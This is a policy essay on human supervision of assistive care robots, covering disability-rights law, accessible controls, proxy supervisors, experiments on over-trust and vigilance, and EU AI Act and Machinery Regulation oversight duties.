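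The committee goes further than many governments by wanting states to abolish substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for the person. Its original definition listed three features joined by "and", but a 2018 correction to the general comment changed this to "or", so a system now meets the definition if it removes a person's legal capacity for even a single decision. The law of England and Wales still allows others to make a decision in an adult's best interests if the adult lacks the mental capacity to make it when it has to be made. The committee still holds its view, and in 2025 it told North Korea to abolish guardianship, according to a compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

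Article 12 is relevant to robots that lift or wash people, because agreeing to be lifted or washed is consent to touch, and the committee recommends that decisions about a person's physical integrity require her own free and informed consent. Telling a robot to fetch water has no legal effect, but the committee also reads the convention as giving disabled people control over their everyday lives. If a disabled user can't control the robot, the designer should therefore first change the controls, allow more time or arrange for someone to help her use them, and hand control to another person only if that fails.

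Support has limits, though. People have legal capacity even when they are asleep, but they can't supervise a robot then, and explanation may never help the woman notice that her foot is caught. She can keep the right to refuse a lift while someone else watches the blanket. She can also decide, on a good afternoon, that the robot must never touch her at night, which gives her some control over hours when she can't supervise it.

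### Controls that more people can use

With better controls, some people whom others would consider unable to supervise a robot can do so. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 39-year-old man who has complete paralysis and loss of sensation from a spinal cord injury. He wore fabric sleeves with 128 electrodes on each forearm, which picked up the faint muscle signals that remain when he tries to move his hands. Over twelve days at home, he used these signals to control a Stretch 3 robot, with which he drank, opened doors and photographed an aquarium.

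Much of the design protects him from misread signals. The software sends a gesture command only if at least six of the last eleven readings agree, which takes about a quarter to half a second, and it treats uncertain readings as rest. A screen shows him the robot's camera views and the gesture the software has detected, and he can practise in a neutral mode that sends nothing to the robot. He starts and stops gesture control by voice. Yang and colleagues report that unintended movements were rare and usually small. But a researcher retrained the software a median of twice a day, so the man wasn't yet running the system alone. Treating uncertain readings as rest is also more suitable for a robot that fetches things than for one that is holding somebody up.

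*Independence in the Home* (Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a man with quadriplegia who doesn't speak, so he can't use voice commands. He steered a robot with head movements and switched modes with a clicker, and used it to move his blanket and wipe his face. A robot with only one input method will always exclude somebody, and even a person who can normally use that method may lose it for an evening through tiredness or a sore throat. At least the stop command needs a second input method.

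Feeding robots show the difference between operating a robot and supervising it. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), eight people with motor impairments directed the robot through a tablet, but an experimenter with the stop button was always present. The University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) describes a newer arm whose user picks each bite in an app and can stop the arm with a "kill button". Gordon et al. (2024) connect the emergency stop to a standard accessibility button with an ordinary audio cable, so users could probably plug in whatever switch suits their body.

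The Barcelona feeding robot came in three versions. In the first, patients pressed a button for each step. In the second, they looked at the robot and opened their mouths. The third added spoken prompts to the second. Three patients used each version for five meals, and Vallès-Peris and colleagues saw no difference in how the 45 meals went. The patients reported a stronger sense of autonomy, even though they couldn't choose their dessert and custard ran off the spoon. Vallès-Peris and colleagues attribute this to the patients' trust in the whole network of people and devices that cared for them. That is plausible, since a roboticist, a nurse and a health assistant attended every meal, but their presence also makes the patients' satisfaction weak evidence of whether they could have supervised the robot alone.

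*Control Without Control* (2026) proposes that people may feel in control of a robot that responds to natural signals, such as a glance or an open mouth, even if they have no explicit control input. This would spare a tired person a lot of effort. But feeling in control isn't enough for oversight. An open mouth may be a yawn, so the person also needs a stop signal that the robot can't mistake for anything else. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) found, however, that more assistance can weaken people's sense of control. It suggests accepting slightly worse performance to preserve that sense, but cautions that the result may not hold for disabled users.

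For people with dementia, *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* recommends stable phrasing, few choices, explanations the robot can repeat and enough time to answer, and says these can matter more than fluent conversation. In interviews by Akinrintoyo and Salomons, which included nobody with dementia, a professional carer said that people with dementia could work out the time themselves once there was a clock in the room. A family carer said they looked at the clock and forgot again right after. A plain signal from a robot, such as a light that means "I am about to move", may well have the same mixed success.

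In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked nursing home residents about a planned robot that would walk them to therapy. These residents had more specific wishes. They wanted the robot to overtake them on the left, adjust its speed and signal as it passed. These requests are easy to meet, but a designer who only listed the elderly as a vulnerable group would be unlikely to guess them.

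### Supervising on someone else's behalf

When support isn't enough, a relative, carer or institution may act as proxy supervisor. A proxy needs a working way to stop the robot and the authority to act for this user in this matter. Paying her mother's bills, for example, doesn't give a daughter the authority to decide when a robot may undress her mother, though families easily assume they have such authority.

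The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities sets conditions for supporters that would suit proxy supervisors well. The person must be able to choose the supporter and end the arrangement at any time, and outsiders must be able to check who the supporter is and challenge them for ignoring the person's wishes. This could mean giving each proxy a named account in the robot's software, with listed powers and an expiry date. The committee also criticises the common practice of giving directors of institutions legal control over residents, so a care home shouldn't treat a signed admission form as permission for everything its robots do. For children, the convention keeps best interests as a primary consideration and gives weight to their views according to age and maturity, so parents start with an authority over their child that adult children don't have over a parent.

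Proxies who supervise a robot for its user have their own interests, which can differ from the user's. A mental health practitioner told Akinrintoyo and Salomons that it would be a much better outcome if a robot got someone back to bed without disturbing the carer. Often it would be. One family carer in the same study said that nights were the worst and that they couldn't go on. But the robot might also persuade a woman who needed the toilet to go back to bed, and a carer who decides how readily it raises an alert has an interest in being woken less often. Ten of the 14 interviewees wanted the robot to involve a carer in some situations, such as a safety risk or uncertainty. Someone other than the carer who gets woken should probably review which situations trigger an alert.

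*Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* points out that care systems commonly assume that a relative is always available to ask, which excludes people who live alone, have strained family relationships or have carers who are already overloaded. It recommends that a professional service step in for them, and opposes letting the machine make more of the serious decisions.

Supervision can also turn into surveillance of the user. Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024), in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, imagine María, who lives alone after a stroke and has refused both a nurse and assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, offers her a robot that monitors her health and sends him alerts, but she dislikes it. Ghosh and colleagues call it paternalism if Matthew imposes the robot on her, or whenever the robot alerts him without her consent. They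 leave open what Matthew should do if he and María can't agree and she is at risk of another stroke.

One way to limit what a proxy sees is to ask whether the proxy is watching the robot or the person. To supervise the robot, Matthew would need to know if it had knocked his mother over or was blocking her door, but not when she got up or who came to visit. The test is imperfect because watching the robot inevitably reveals something about the person next to it, but most of the alerts María objects to would fail it. Professionals disagree about such cases too. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study in which carers thought that filming an older person in the bathroom to detect falls was part of their duty, while medical staff gave more weight to dignity and to the person's request to stop. The designers responded with software that analyses the position of the person's joints and doesn't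 store the camera data.

### When user and proxy give opposite orders

All but one of the caregivers in *Designing for Caregiving* (2022) said a robot should follow a hierarchy of authority, and one suggested that a nurse manager set its priorities. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) similarly draws on a proposal that robots respond to people in ways that suit their roles.

A hierarchy works for errands. *Considerations for End-User Development in the Caregiving Domain* (2024) describes a scenario in which a robot is refilling residents' water when someone falls. The carer has to help, so they send the robot to tell an anxious resident that her shower will be late. A ranking of tasks determines whether the robot delivers the message or finishes refilling the water first. A hierarchy works badly when the robot touches people, because it could easily give the lowest priority to the resident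 being touched.

When a robot receives conflicting orders about touch, it seems better to rank the orders than the people who gave them. An order to stop or keep away would override an order to touch, whoever gave it, and only the user or someone with authority for that decision could allow contact again. The robot would have to treat "stop" as an order to go to a safe state.

Proxies could abuse this rule. If the engineer's son could cancel every walk from his phone, he would be using a safety feature to run her life. A proxy's stop should therefore cover only immediate physical danger and expire soon afterwards, so that she can start the robot again. The UN committee insists that protection respect a person's right to take risks and make mistakes, which may include walking on an icy path.

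### The scheduled bath

Suppose the daughter of the woman in the care home has booked her mother a bath every Tuesday at ten. A robot comes to take the woman to the bathroom and help her wash, and one Tuesday she says no.

The robot should not touch her, because the bath hasn't started and can wait. It may ask again. In Zhong and Schmiedel's study, every group except the residents wanted the robot to encourage someone who refused therapy, but all agreed that the resident should make the final decision. "It should motivate but not decide," one relative said. A therapist said that staff try at least twice, but doubted that a robot could judge when to say more. Since repeated correction can distress people with dementia, one calm offer is probably enough. The robot shouldn't say that her daughter will be upset, because that comes close to the manipulation the UN committee warns against. It should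 then leave and tell a carer.

The carer can find out what the woman objects to. She may always have bathed in the evening, the bathroom may be cold, or she may not want a machine near her when she is naked, and each has a simple remedy. The daughter's booking is a request to the home and some evidence of the family's wishes, but it isn't her mother's consent. If the daughter says her mother was always particular about being clean, that is evidence of what her mother wants and a good reason for the carer to try again after lunch.

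The case gets harder if the woman refuses for three weeks and her skin begins to break down. Ghosh and colleagues accept that good care can sometimes mean overriding a decision, and mention carers who step in to keep people with dementia safe. The UN committee's position leaves very little room for that. A robot maker can't settle this dispute and shouldn't try to do so in the software. Staff can offer a wash at the basin first. If they decide to override her, a named person should make that decision on the day, and people should carry it out without the robot, because they can feel her resist.

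She might also agree to the bath and change her mind in the water. If the robot just stopped moving, she would be left wet, cold and at risk of slipping. It should stop washing her at once and keep her steady while a carer helps her out and covers her. The carer therefore has to be in the room before the bath begins.

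## How well people supervise robots in practice

A carer at the bathside can protect the woman only if the carer notices when the robot does something wrong and is willing to overrule it. Experiments on noticing errors and overruling robots have often had discouraging results, but most were done in settings unlike a care home.

### Following a robot that has already failed

In the best-known experiment on over-trust in robots, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech staged a fire. They recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students. Each followed a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, not knowing that a hidden researcher was steering it. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteer sat behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the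 corridor and set off an alarm. The robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had come in through.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that all 26 people in its main experiment followed a robot during a staged emergency, although half had watched it get lost minutes earlier. Other participants took part in smaller tests of other failures. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

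The researchers were unsure what this meant, because participants might have known they were safe, or followed the robot out of politeness or to complete the experiment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust*, an analysis from 2021, suggests that danger may make people more willing to shift responsibility to the robot. If so, a carer would be most inclined to defer to a lifting robot when the lift is going wrong.

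A later virtual experiment looks less alarming. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports how many participants followed a robot that led them all the way to an exit, and how many followed a chain of robots that pointed the way.

| What the participant had seen | Followed one robot all the way | Followed a chain of robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
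| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| An earlier mistake and a crowd running the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

When no crowd was in sight, an earlier mistake by a single robot deterred few people from following it. When a crowd was running the other way, the same mistake cut the share who followed the robot from 45% to under 12%. Remembering a robot's fault from last week may therefore influence a carer much more if a colleague openly disagrees with the robot. These participants were at their computers, though, and Wagner says attempts to confirm his laboratory's simulations with physical robots have had mixed results.

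Carers are more likely to get an odd request from a robot than to face a fire. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, tested 40 people in a house at the University of Hertfordshire. In the scenario, each person had come to have lunch with a friend, who was out, and met the friend's robot instead. The robot either worked smoothly or made mistakes, such as driving in the wrong direction. It then asked the visitor to throw away unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and log in to the friend's laptop with a password it supplied.

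Visitors who met the faulty robot rated it as less trustworthy but complied with its requests about as often as the other visitors. The University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports overall compliance of 89.4%. Compliance did differ significantly depending on whether the effects of a request could be undone, so visitors were still giving some thought to the requests.

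The participants' explanations weaken the result somewhat. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), by the same team, reports that 26 of the 40 described blindly following instructions or something similar. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, and more may have had this in mind, because nobody asked them directly. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. This may be less of a flaw than it looks, because a carer could similarly see a robot as an extension of her employer.

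People may be less willing to comply with robots outside the laboratory. Harvard SEAS's *automaton we trust* describes a field test in which a robot asked people to let it into a student residence. People on their own admitted it in 19% of trials and groups in 71%. The low figure for people on their own contrasts with the compliance in Hertfordshire. Being in a group also made people more likely to do what the robot asked, whereas in Wagner's experiment it made them leave the robot. A second carer therefore probably helps only if she forms her own view.

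### Newer findings on trust

Later research has not settled the matter. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) reported two experiments that simulated life-or-death decisions under uncertainty. Participants often reversed their judgment when a robot disagreed, although the robot had introduced itself as fallible. Because its advice was random, these reversals are a nearly pure example of automation bias. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) found that people tended to follow a family healthcare robot's recommendation when it contradicted human memory. This is weaker evidence of a mistake, since a robot's record may well be more accurate than a person's memory.

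Two recent papers report that people trust faulty robots less, but lower trust ratings are poor evidence that anyone would press stop. In 2026, *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* reported that participants clearly told faulty robots from correct ones and trusted the faulty ones less. A 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services*, describes a study in which older adults lost trust in a robot that made a medication error, however warm its manner. Both results concern how people feel about a robot. The visitors in Hertfordshire also rated the faulty robot lower, but they still poured juice into the plant.

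People do not always obey robots, either. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) summarises earlier work in which participants protested more when a robot, rather than a human, told them to do a tedious task. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people comply more with an authoritative robot. Many people will probably go along with a robot they know to be unreliable, especially in an unfamiliar situation where nobody contradicts it. How often a trained carer would do so is unknown.

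### Children and a robot's opinion

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) used the psychologist Solomon Asch's test from the 1950s. After hearing others in the room answer, participants say aloud which of three lines matches a target line. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all give the same wrong answer. Sixty adults did this alone, with three people who were in on the experiment, or with three humanoid robots 58 cm tall. The adults made more errors when the people were wrong, but not when the robots were.

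The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, either alone or with the robots. The children with robots did worse, but only in the rounds where the robots were wrong. In those rounds, 74% of their errors matched the robots' answer, so distraction alone does not explain the result.

No children took the test with other children, so it is unknown whether robots influence them more or less than classmates do. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* cites an older experiment in which 42% of children aged six to eight conformed to their classmates, but the two studies are too different to compare directly. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that adults might bond with larger robots, so adults would not necessarily resist the influence of a humanoid their own height.

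Later studies found more mixed results. Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues (2025), in *Who will you imitate?*, had 72 children aged nine to 14 play a miming game in groups of four, led by the same model of robot. When the robot mimed an action strangely, the children tended to ignore it and copy one another. They were more likely to imitate the robot if the quickest members of their group did. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026), in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, had 22 secondary school students work on a geometry problem with a robot, one at a time. All of them had produced evidence for the correct solution when the robot proposed a wrong one. Three accepted the wrong solution at once, another 11 accepted it after a debate, and eight never did.

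Age alone can't explain this, because the older students gave in more readily than the children in the game. The difference may be that the students were alone with a robot that argued well. In *What Thats Not a Chair!*, even children aged three to five based their trust in a robot on its previous errors, much as they would with a person. All these studies are small, and they involve lines, gestures and geometry, not anything that could hurt a child. Still, a parent in the next room shouldn't count on a child who is alone with a talkative robot to contradict it.

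### Watching something that rarely goes wrong

Even a carer who distrusts the robot has to notice a trapped foot. Norman Mackworth began the laboratory study of how well people keep watch in the 1940s, after observing that radar operators detected less the longer they watched. In his experiments, people were reliably worse at detecting brief visual and auditory signals after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) still calls this decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though its cause remains in dispute.

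Researchers disagree about why observers start to miss signals, and the reason affects what would help someone supervising a robot. The observer may have become less able to tell a signal from the background. Researchers measure this sensitivity as d′, the distance between the average signal and the average non-signal, divided by their standard deviation. The observer may also be as sensitive as before but want more evidence before reporting anything, or may have stopped looking. A carer watching a lift might fail to see that the arm is moving oddly, see it but wait to be sure, or be thinking about the resident next door. A clearer display would help most with the first problem, and permission to stop the robot on suspicion alone would help with the second, but neither would do much for a carer who isn't paying attention.

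Some early researchers thought that people miss signals mainly because they hesitate to report them when events come slowly, and because they become less sensitive to them when events come fast. Klein and Feltmate note that later work has challenged the claim about sensitivity. Rarity also seems to matter. In a 1969 experiment where targets appeared in 2% to 36% of trials, observers detected a smaller share of them when they were rarer. Classic laboratory tasks showed about 30 signals an hour, whereas a decent care robot might fail once a month. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* reports that the demands of the task affect how soon and how steeply attention declines, so the older experiments don't show how long someone can safely supervise a robot.

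Studies of people watching robots are often much shorter than a shift. Participants in *Attune* (2026) watched videos of two home robots for eight minutes, whereas a night carer has to stay attentive for about sixty times as long. The researchers asked participants to talk aloud to the robots so that they wouldn't lose focus.

Reliable automation also makes supervisors' jobs harder by taking over the routine work that would have given them the experience they need to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation". If a robot has done every lift for a year and then fails with a resident half out of bed, the carer has to take over when she is out of practice.

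In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people supervise an AI agent that writes software. Thirty-six people did programming tasks with the agent, which wrote correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. They readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

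Robots, like code, can fail visibly or silently, although watching a lift is different from reading code. Everyone notices when a robot drops a cup, but a smooth lift of a woman with an unrecorded sore hip looks the same as a good lift. A supervisor's confidence is very little evidence that the supervisor would catch the problem.

### Alarms and extra work

Alerts are meant to spare carers from constant watching, but even a rate of false alerts that can seem low takes up their time. Suppose one carer looks after 30 residents on an eight-hour night shift, and the home's robot raises one false alert per resident per night. The carer gets a false alert every 16 minutes on average. If each takes four minutes to check, she spends two hours of the shift checking false alerts.

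Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, warn that staff may disable even capable systems if the alerts disrupt their work. They also want staff to be able to recover a robot from a fault without technical expertise. A stuck robot is one more obstacle in corridors full of walking frames, wheelchairs and hoists. Care home staff can learn to reset it, but in a private house the next person able to help may not visit for a long time.

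The cases described earlier give mixed evidence on whether robots save staff work overall. Brenda Marquis gained hours a day, but the trials of the Barcelona feeding robot and the muscle-controlled robot took up the time of staff or researchers. Staffing in a pilot is a poor guide to routine use, since extra people are there partly for safety and partly to collect data. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues propose measuring false alarms per day, time to recover from faults and staff workload. These would be much better measures of whether robots save work than a robot's success rate.

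There is very little evidence on how well people supervise robots that act by themselves. Of the 93 remote-care systems that Ragusa and colleagues reviewed, only four had reached sustained use, and those four only analyse, alert or recommend. Another 22 prepare or carry out actions, but only seven of those had reached a pilot or a test with real users, so claims that a robot will relieve the night shift are mostly forecasts.

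### Remedies that people have tried

Telling people to be careful seems to do little. In Mackworth's experiments, urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. The robot that told people it could make mistakes still swayed them with random advice. Explanations didn't help either in *Who Should I Believe?*, where people over-trusted the robot whether it communicated with low or high transparency. One experiment can't show that every kind of explanation fails, but a manufacturer that relies on explanations should have to show that they change what people do.

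Robots that display uncertainty might be easier to supervise, but the evidence for this is weak. The robot in the geometry study defended its wrong answer in a neutral tone and gave no sign of doubt. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that this made it seem more credible, and that signalling uncertainty might help students resist wrong answers. They did not test this hypothesis. A display could also help only with errors that the robot can detect, so it would not signal uncertainty about a blanket that the robot's sensors had missed.

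*Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* reports an experiment in which a robot chatted with people to build rapport before a task and then made errors. These people trusted the robot less than those who had skipped the chat did.

The fire experiment suggests that showing carers a robot failing is not enough to help them supervise it, at least when the next situation looks different. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust even rose after participants had experienced a failure. People did better when they had to correct the error themselves. *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping* reports that wearers of a grasping robot recovered from most of its errors. They did not drop significantly more objects than before, and their workload did not change significantly, but their trust fell.

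That study did not compare trained with untrained people, and its users could feel each error in their own hands. It still gives some reason to have carers practise taking over a failed lift rather than watch videos of one. The miming game gives a similar hint, because the children who ignored the robot's odd gestures had been learning to program it. But there was no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the lessons led them to ignore the gestures.

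The best-supported remedies for lapses in attention are breaks and feedback. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in attention. In another experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced missed targets and the slowing of reactions. A home can rotate people who watch a screen, but it can't easily give a break to the only carer in the building. Feedback is also hard to provide when real faults are rare, unless somebody plants harmless test faults for the supervisor to find.

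Simple attention checks are a poor replacement for active supervision. Railways have long required drivers to press a pedal or button at intervals to show that they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) reports that drivers can learn to respond automatically even when they are less vigilant and less aware of the situation. A robot that asks a carer to tap "OK" every minute would probably teach her the same habit. Asking her whether both feet of the woman in bed are free would at least give her a reason to look, though she could learn to answer that without looking too.

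### From student volunteers to night carers

Most of this evidence comes from people unlike those who would supervise care robots. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025) reviews 47 studies of trust among older adults and those who care for them. Most took place in laboratories and relied on participants' own reports of their trust, and many involved healthy older people without age-related disabilities. Some participants saw only pictures or videos of a robot. A few studies recorded behaviour, such as whether people followed a robot's instructions in a timed escape-room task.

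The findings on attention probably apply best to tired carers. Attention declines even in alert volunteers doing a single task, and researchers associate mental fatigue with worse vigilance. A carer in the seventh hour of a night shift probably would not do better, although walking between rooms may keep her more alert than sitting at a screen would.

Over-trust is harder to predict. A carer should be more sceptical than a student who first saw the robot ten minutes ago, because she knows the resident, has seen the robot perform badly and may be held responsible for an injury. But months of good performance could make her less sceptical. In interviews with Dissanayake and colleagues, regular users of AI said they checked a system less after it had repeatedly done well, and some noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking.

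There is too little evidence to estimate how well people with cognitive impairment supervise robots. Salem and colleagues worry that a person with dementia might take an overdose if a faulty robot repeated a medication reminder. That is plausible, but the scenario is hypothetical and their volunteers were between 19 and 60. The results on children don't fill the gap, because adults with dementia differ from children. They may follow a robot that a healthy adult would ignore, or refuse one that nearly every student obeyed. Until researchers include people with dementia in their studies, care homes have no good reason to rely on them to catch a robot's mistakes.

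## What European law requires

Residents and tired carers will miss some of a robot's mistakes, so the legal duties of the robot's maker and the care home matter. The European Union has no single law on care robots. A robot may come under the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation, or the laws on medical devices, toys, radio equipment and consumer products, and often under several at once. Which laws apply depends largely on what the maker sells the robot to do.

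The AI Act contains the most detailed rule on human oversight, but this rule covers only "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use as sensitive, such as recognising emotions. It can also be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and a product law listed in the Act requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. The duties that matter most for robots are among the last to start, on 2 August 2028.

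### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14, the rule on human oversight, begins by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, online edition including the 2026 changes). The bedside robot is in use at three in the morning, so people must be able to oversee it then, not only during the day when a physiotherapist is standing next to it.

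Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are met. This includes risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. An unsteady resident, for example, will sooner or later lean on a delivery robot as if it were a walking frame. If the robot is high-risk, its provider can't dismiss a resulting fall as improper use.

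The third paragraph requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. All three point towards strict measures for a robot that lifts people without asking, at night, in a building with one carer. The provider can build measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design first, as far as technically feasible. This limits a provider's option, which the third paragraph alone would allow, to build in nothing and send the care home a list of instructions.

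The fourth paragraph lists five abilities that the system must give its supervisors, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- They can understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies. The night carer would need to know that the robot can't detect a trapped foot.
- They can remain aware of automation bias.
- They can interpret the system's output correctly. An alert that a resident "has left the bed" may only mean that the mattress sensor no longer registers her weight.
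- They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it does.
- They can intervene, or stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state".

These abilities overlap with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective supervisor. Understanding, monitoring and interpreting provide epistemic access, while overriding and stopping provide causal power. The only ability related to self-control is awareness of automation bias, which is probably the weakest item on the list, since telling people to be careful has done little in experiments. The requirement that the system stop in a safe state is more useful for robots than for most software, because a stop button that leaves a woman hanging in a robot's arms doesn't meet it.

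Article 14 sets no limit on how long a supervisor may take to react. The best argument that it covers time anyway rests on the word "effectively", since a supervisor two minutes away cannot effectively oversee a robot lifting someone. No court can apply that argument to a robot until the rule takes effect. The article requires a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, so it sets no minimum for a robot that lifts a frail woman out of bed.

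### Supervisors in care homes and private homes

Article 26 requires a deployer, such as a care home that uses a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

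Support is probably the hardest of these for the home in the night scene to provide. The carer upstairs may have taken a course and have permission to stop the robot, but she is the only carer in the building. Support could mean a second carer, or a rule that the robot waits until she arrives. However, Article 26 sets no staffing level and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so an inspector who wanted a second carer would have to base the argument on the general word "support".

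A weaker duty on training already applies to AI systems generally, not only high-risk ones. Providers and deployers once had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026, replaced this with a duty to take measures that support literacy. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A care home could probably comply by offering a sensible course, even if its night staff were never able to attend.

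A daughter who buys a robot for her mother's home isn't a deployer and has no duties under Article 26. If the provider has left some oversight measures to the deployer, nobody has a legal duty to carry them out. The wording of Article 14 also fits this case badly. It requires the provider to supply the system "to the deployer" in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee it to do so, but here there is no deployer and nobody has been assigned.

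Article 14 is best read as requiring a provider who sells to families to build the oversight measures into the robot, because a home has no trained staff. The proportionality requirement supports this reading, but the article doesn't state this obligation explicitly. Some households do have a deployer, for example when a home-care agency brings the robot and remains responsible for it. A company whose staff remotely control a robot in someone's home may well be a deployer too, because it uses the system under its own authority.

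### Why machinery left the direct regime

The AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as toys and medical devices, its high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, most of the Act doesn't apply directly, and the requirements have to come through the product laws. The amendment of 2026 moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Most robots that aren't medical devices or toys are machines, so Articles 14 and 26 will not directly govern the high-risk AI inside them.

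The European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by a law. The European Parliament and Council require these rules to apply by 2 August 2028 and to ensure protection consistent with the AI Act. The rules must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

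The argument for the move is that it spares manufacturers a double assessment by putting a machine and its AI components under one main set of rules. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, gives the example of a vision system that detects people near a machine. Without the change, a manufacturer might have had to assess the vision system under the AI Act and then assess the whole machine, including that system, under the Machinery Regulation.

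The saving may be smaller than it sounds, because the Act already let companies assess AI risks as part of the risk and quality management they do under other laws. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) described this as a single compliance framework that avoided "any possible duplication". A small robot maker could still benefit from having one law to consult and, eventually, one set of standards.

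Writing in Social Europe in August 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argued against the move. In its example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, the driver has to brake by hand, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The ETUC fears that the delegated acts will weaken the Act's safeguards, and that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude such braking systems. It also argues that letting manufacturers use AI Act standards in the meantime is no substitute for law, because a standard can only explain how to meet an existing duty.

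Some of this is overstated. The ETUC says the move created a gap until August 2028, but the same amendment postponed the high-risk rules for all the other listed products to that date, so machinery would have had to wait anyway. The amended definition of a safety component covers anything meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which plainly includes emergency braking. The Machinery Regulation also has its own requirements for machines that learn.

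The ETUC's worry about content is better founded, because "reflect" leaves the Commission a good deal of discretion. For care homes, the most serious omission is Article 26, which the delegated acts are not required to reflect. It is left out because machinery law regulates the people who make and sell machines and largely leaves their use to national law and workplace safety law. But workplace safety law protects the carer more clearly than the resident. If the delegated acts copied Article 14 and still allowed manufacturers to leave measures to the deployer, machinery law would oblige nobody to carry out those measures, and a care home would be in nearly the same position as a family. The Commission could avoid that by requiring manufacturers to build in whatever a user's safety depends on.

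### What the Machinery Regulation asks of a robot

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Its Annex III sets the health and safety requirements for design. These apply to every machine the regulation covers, with or without AI, whether it is made for consumers or professionals. For many robots, they will be the main rules on oversight for years.

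The regulation defines an autonomous mobile machine as one with a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. "Where relevant", such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets someone receive information and alerts from it remotely. The supervisor can use this function only to stop or start the machine or to move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands must work only while the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are operational. The machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function isn't active.

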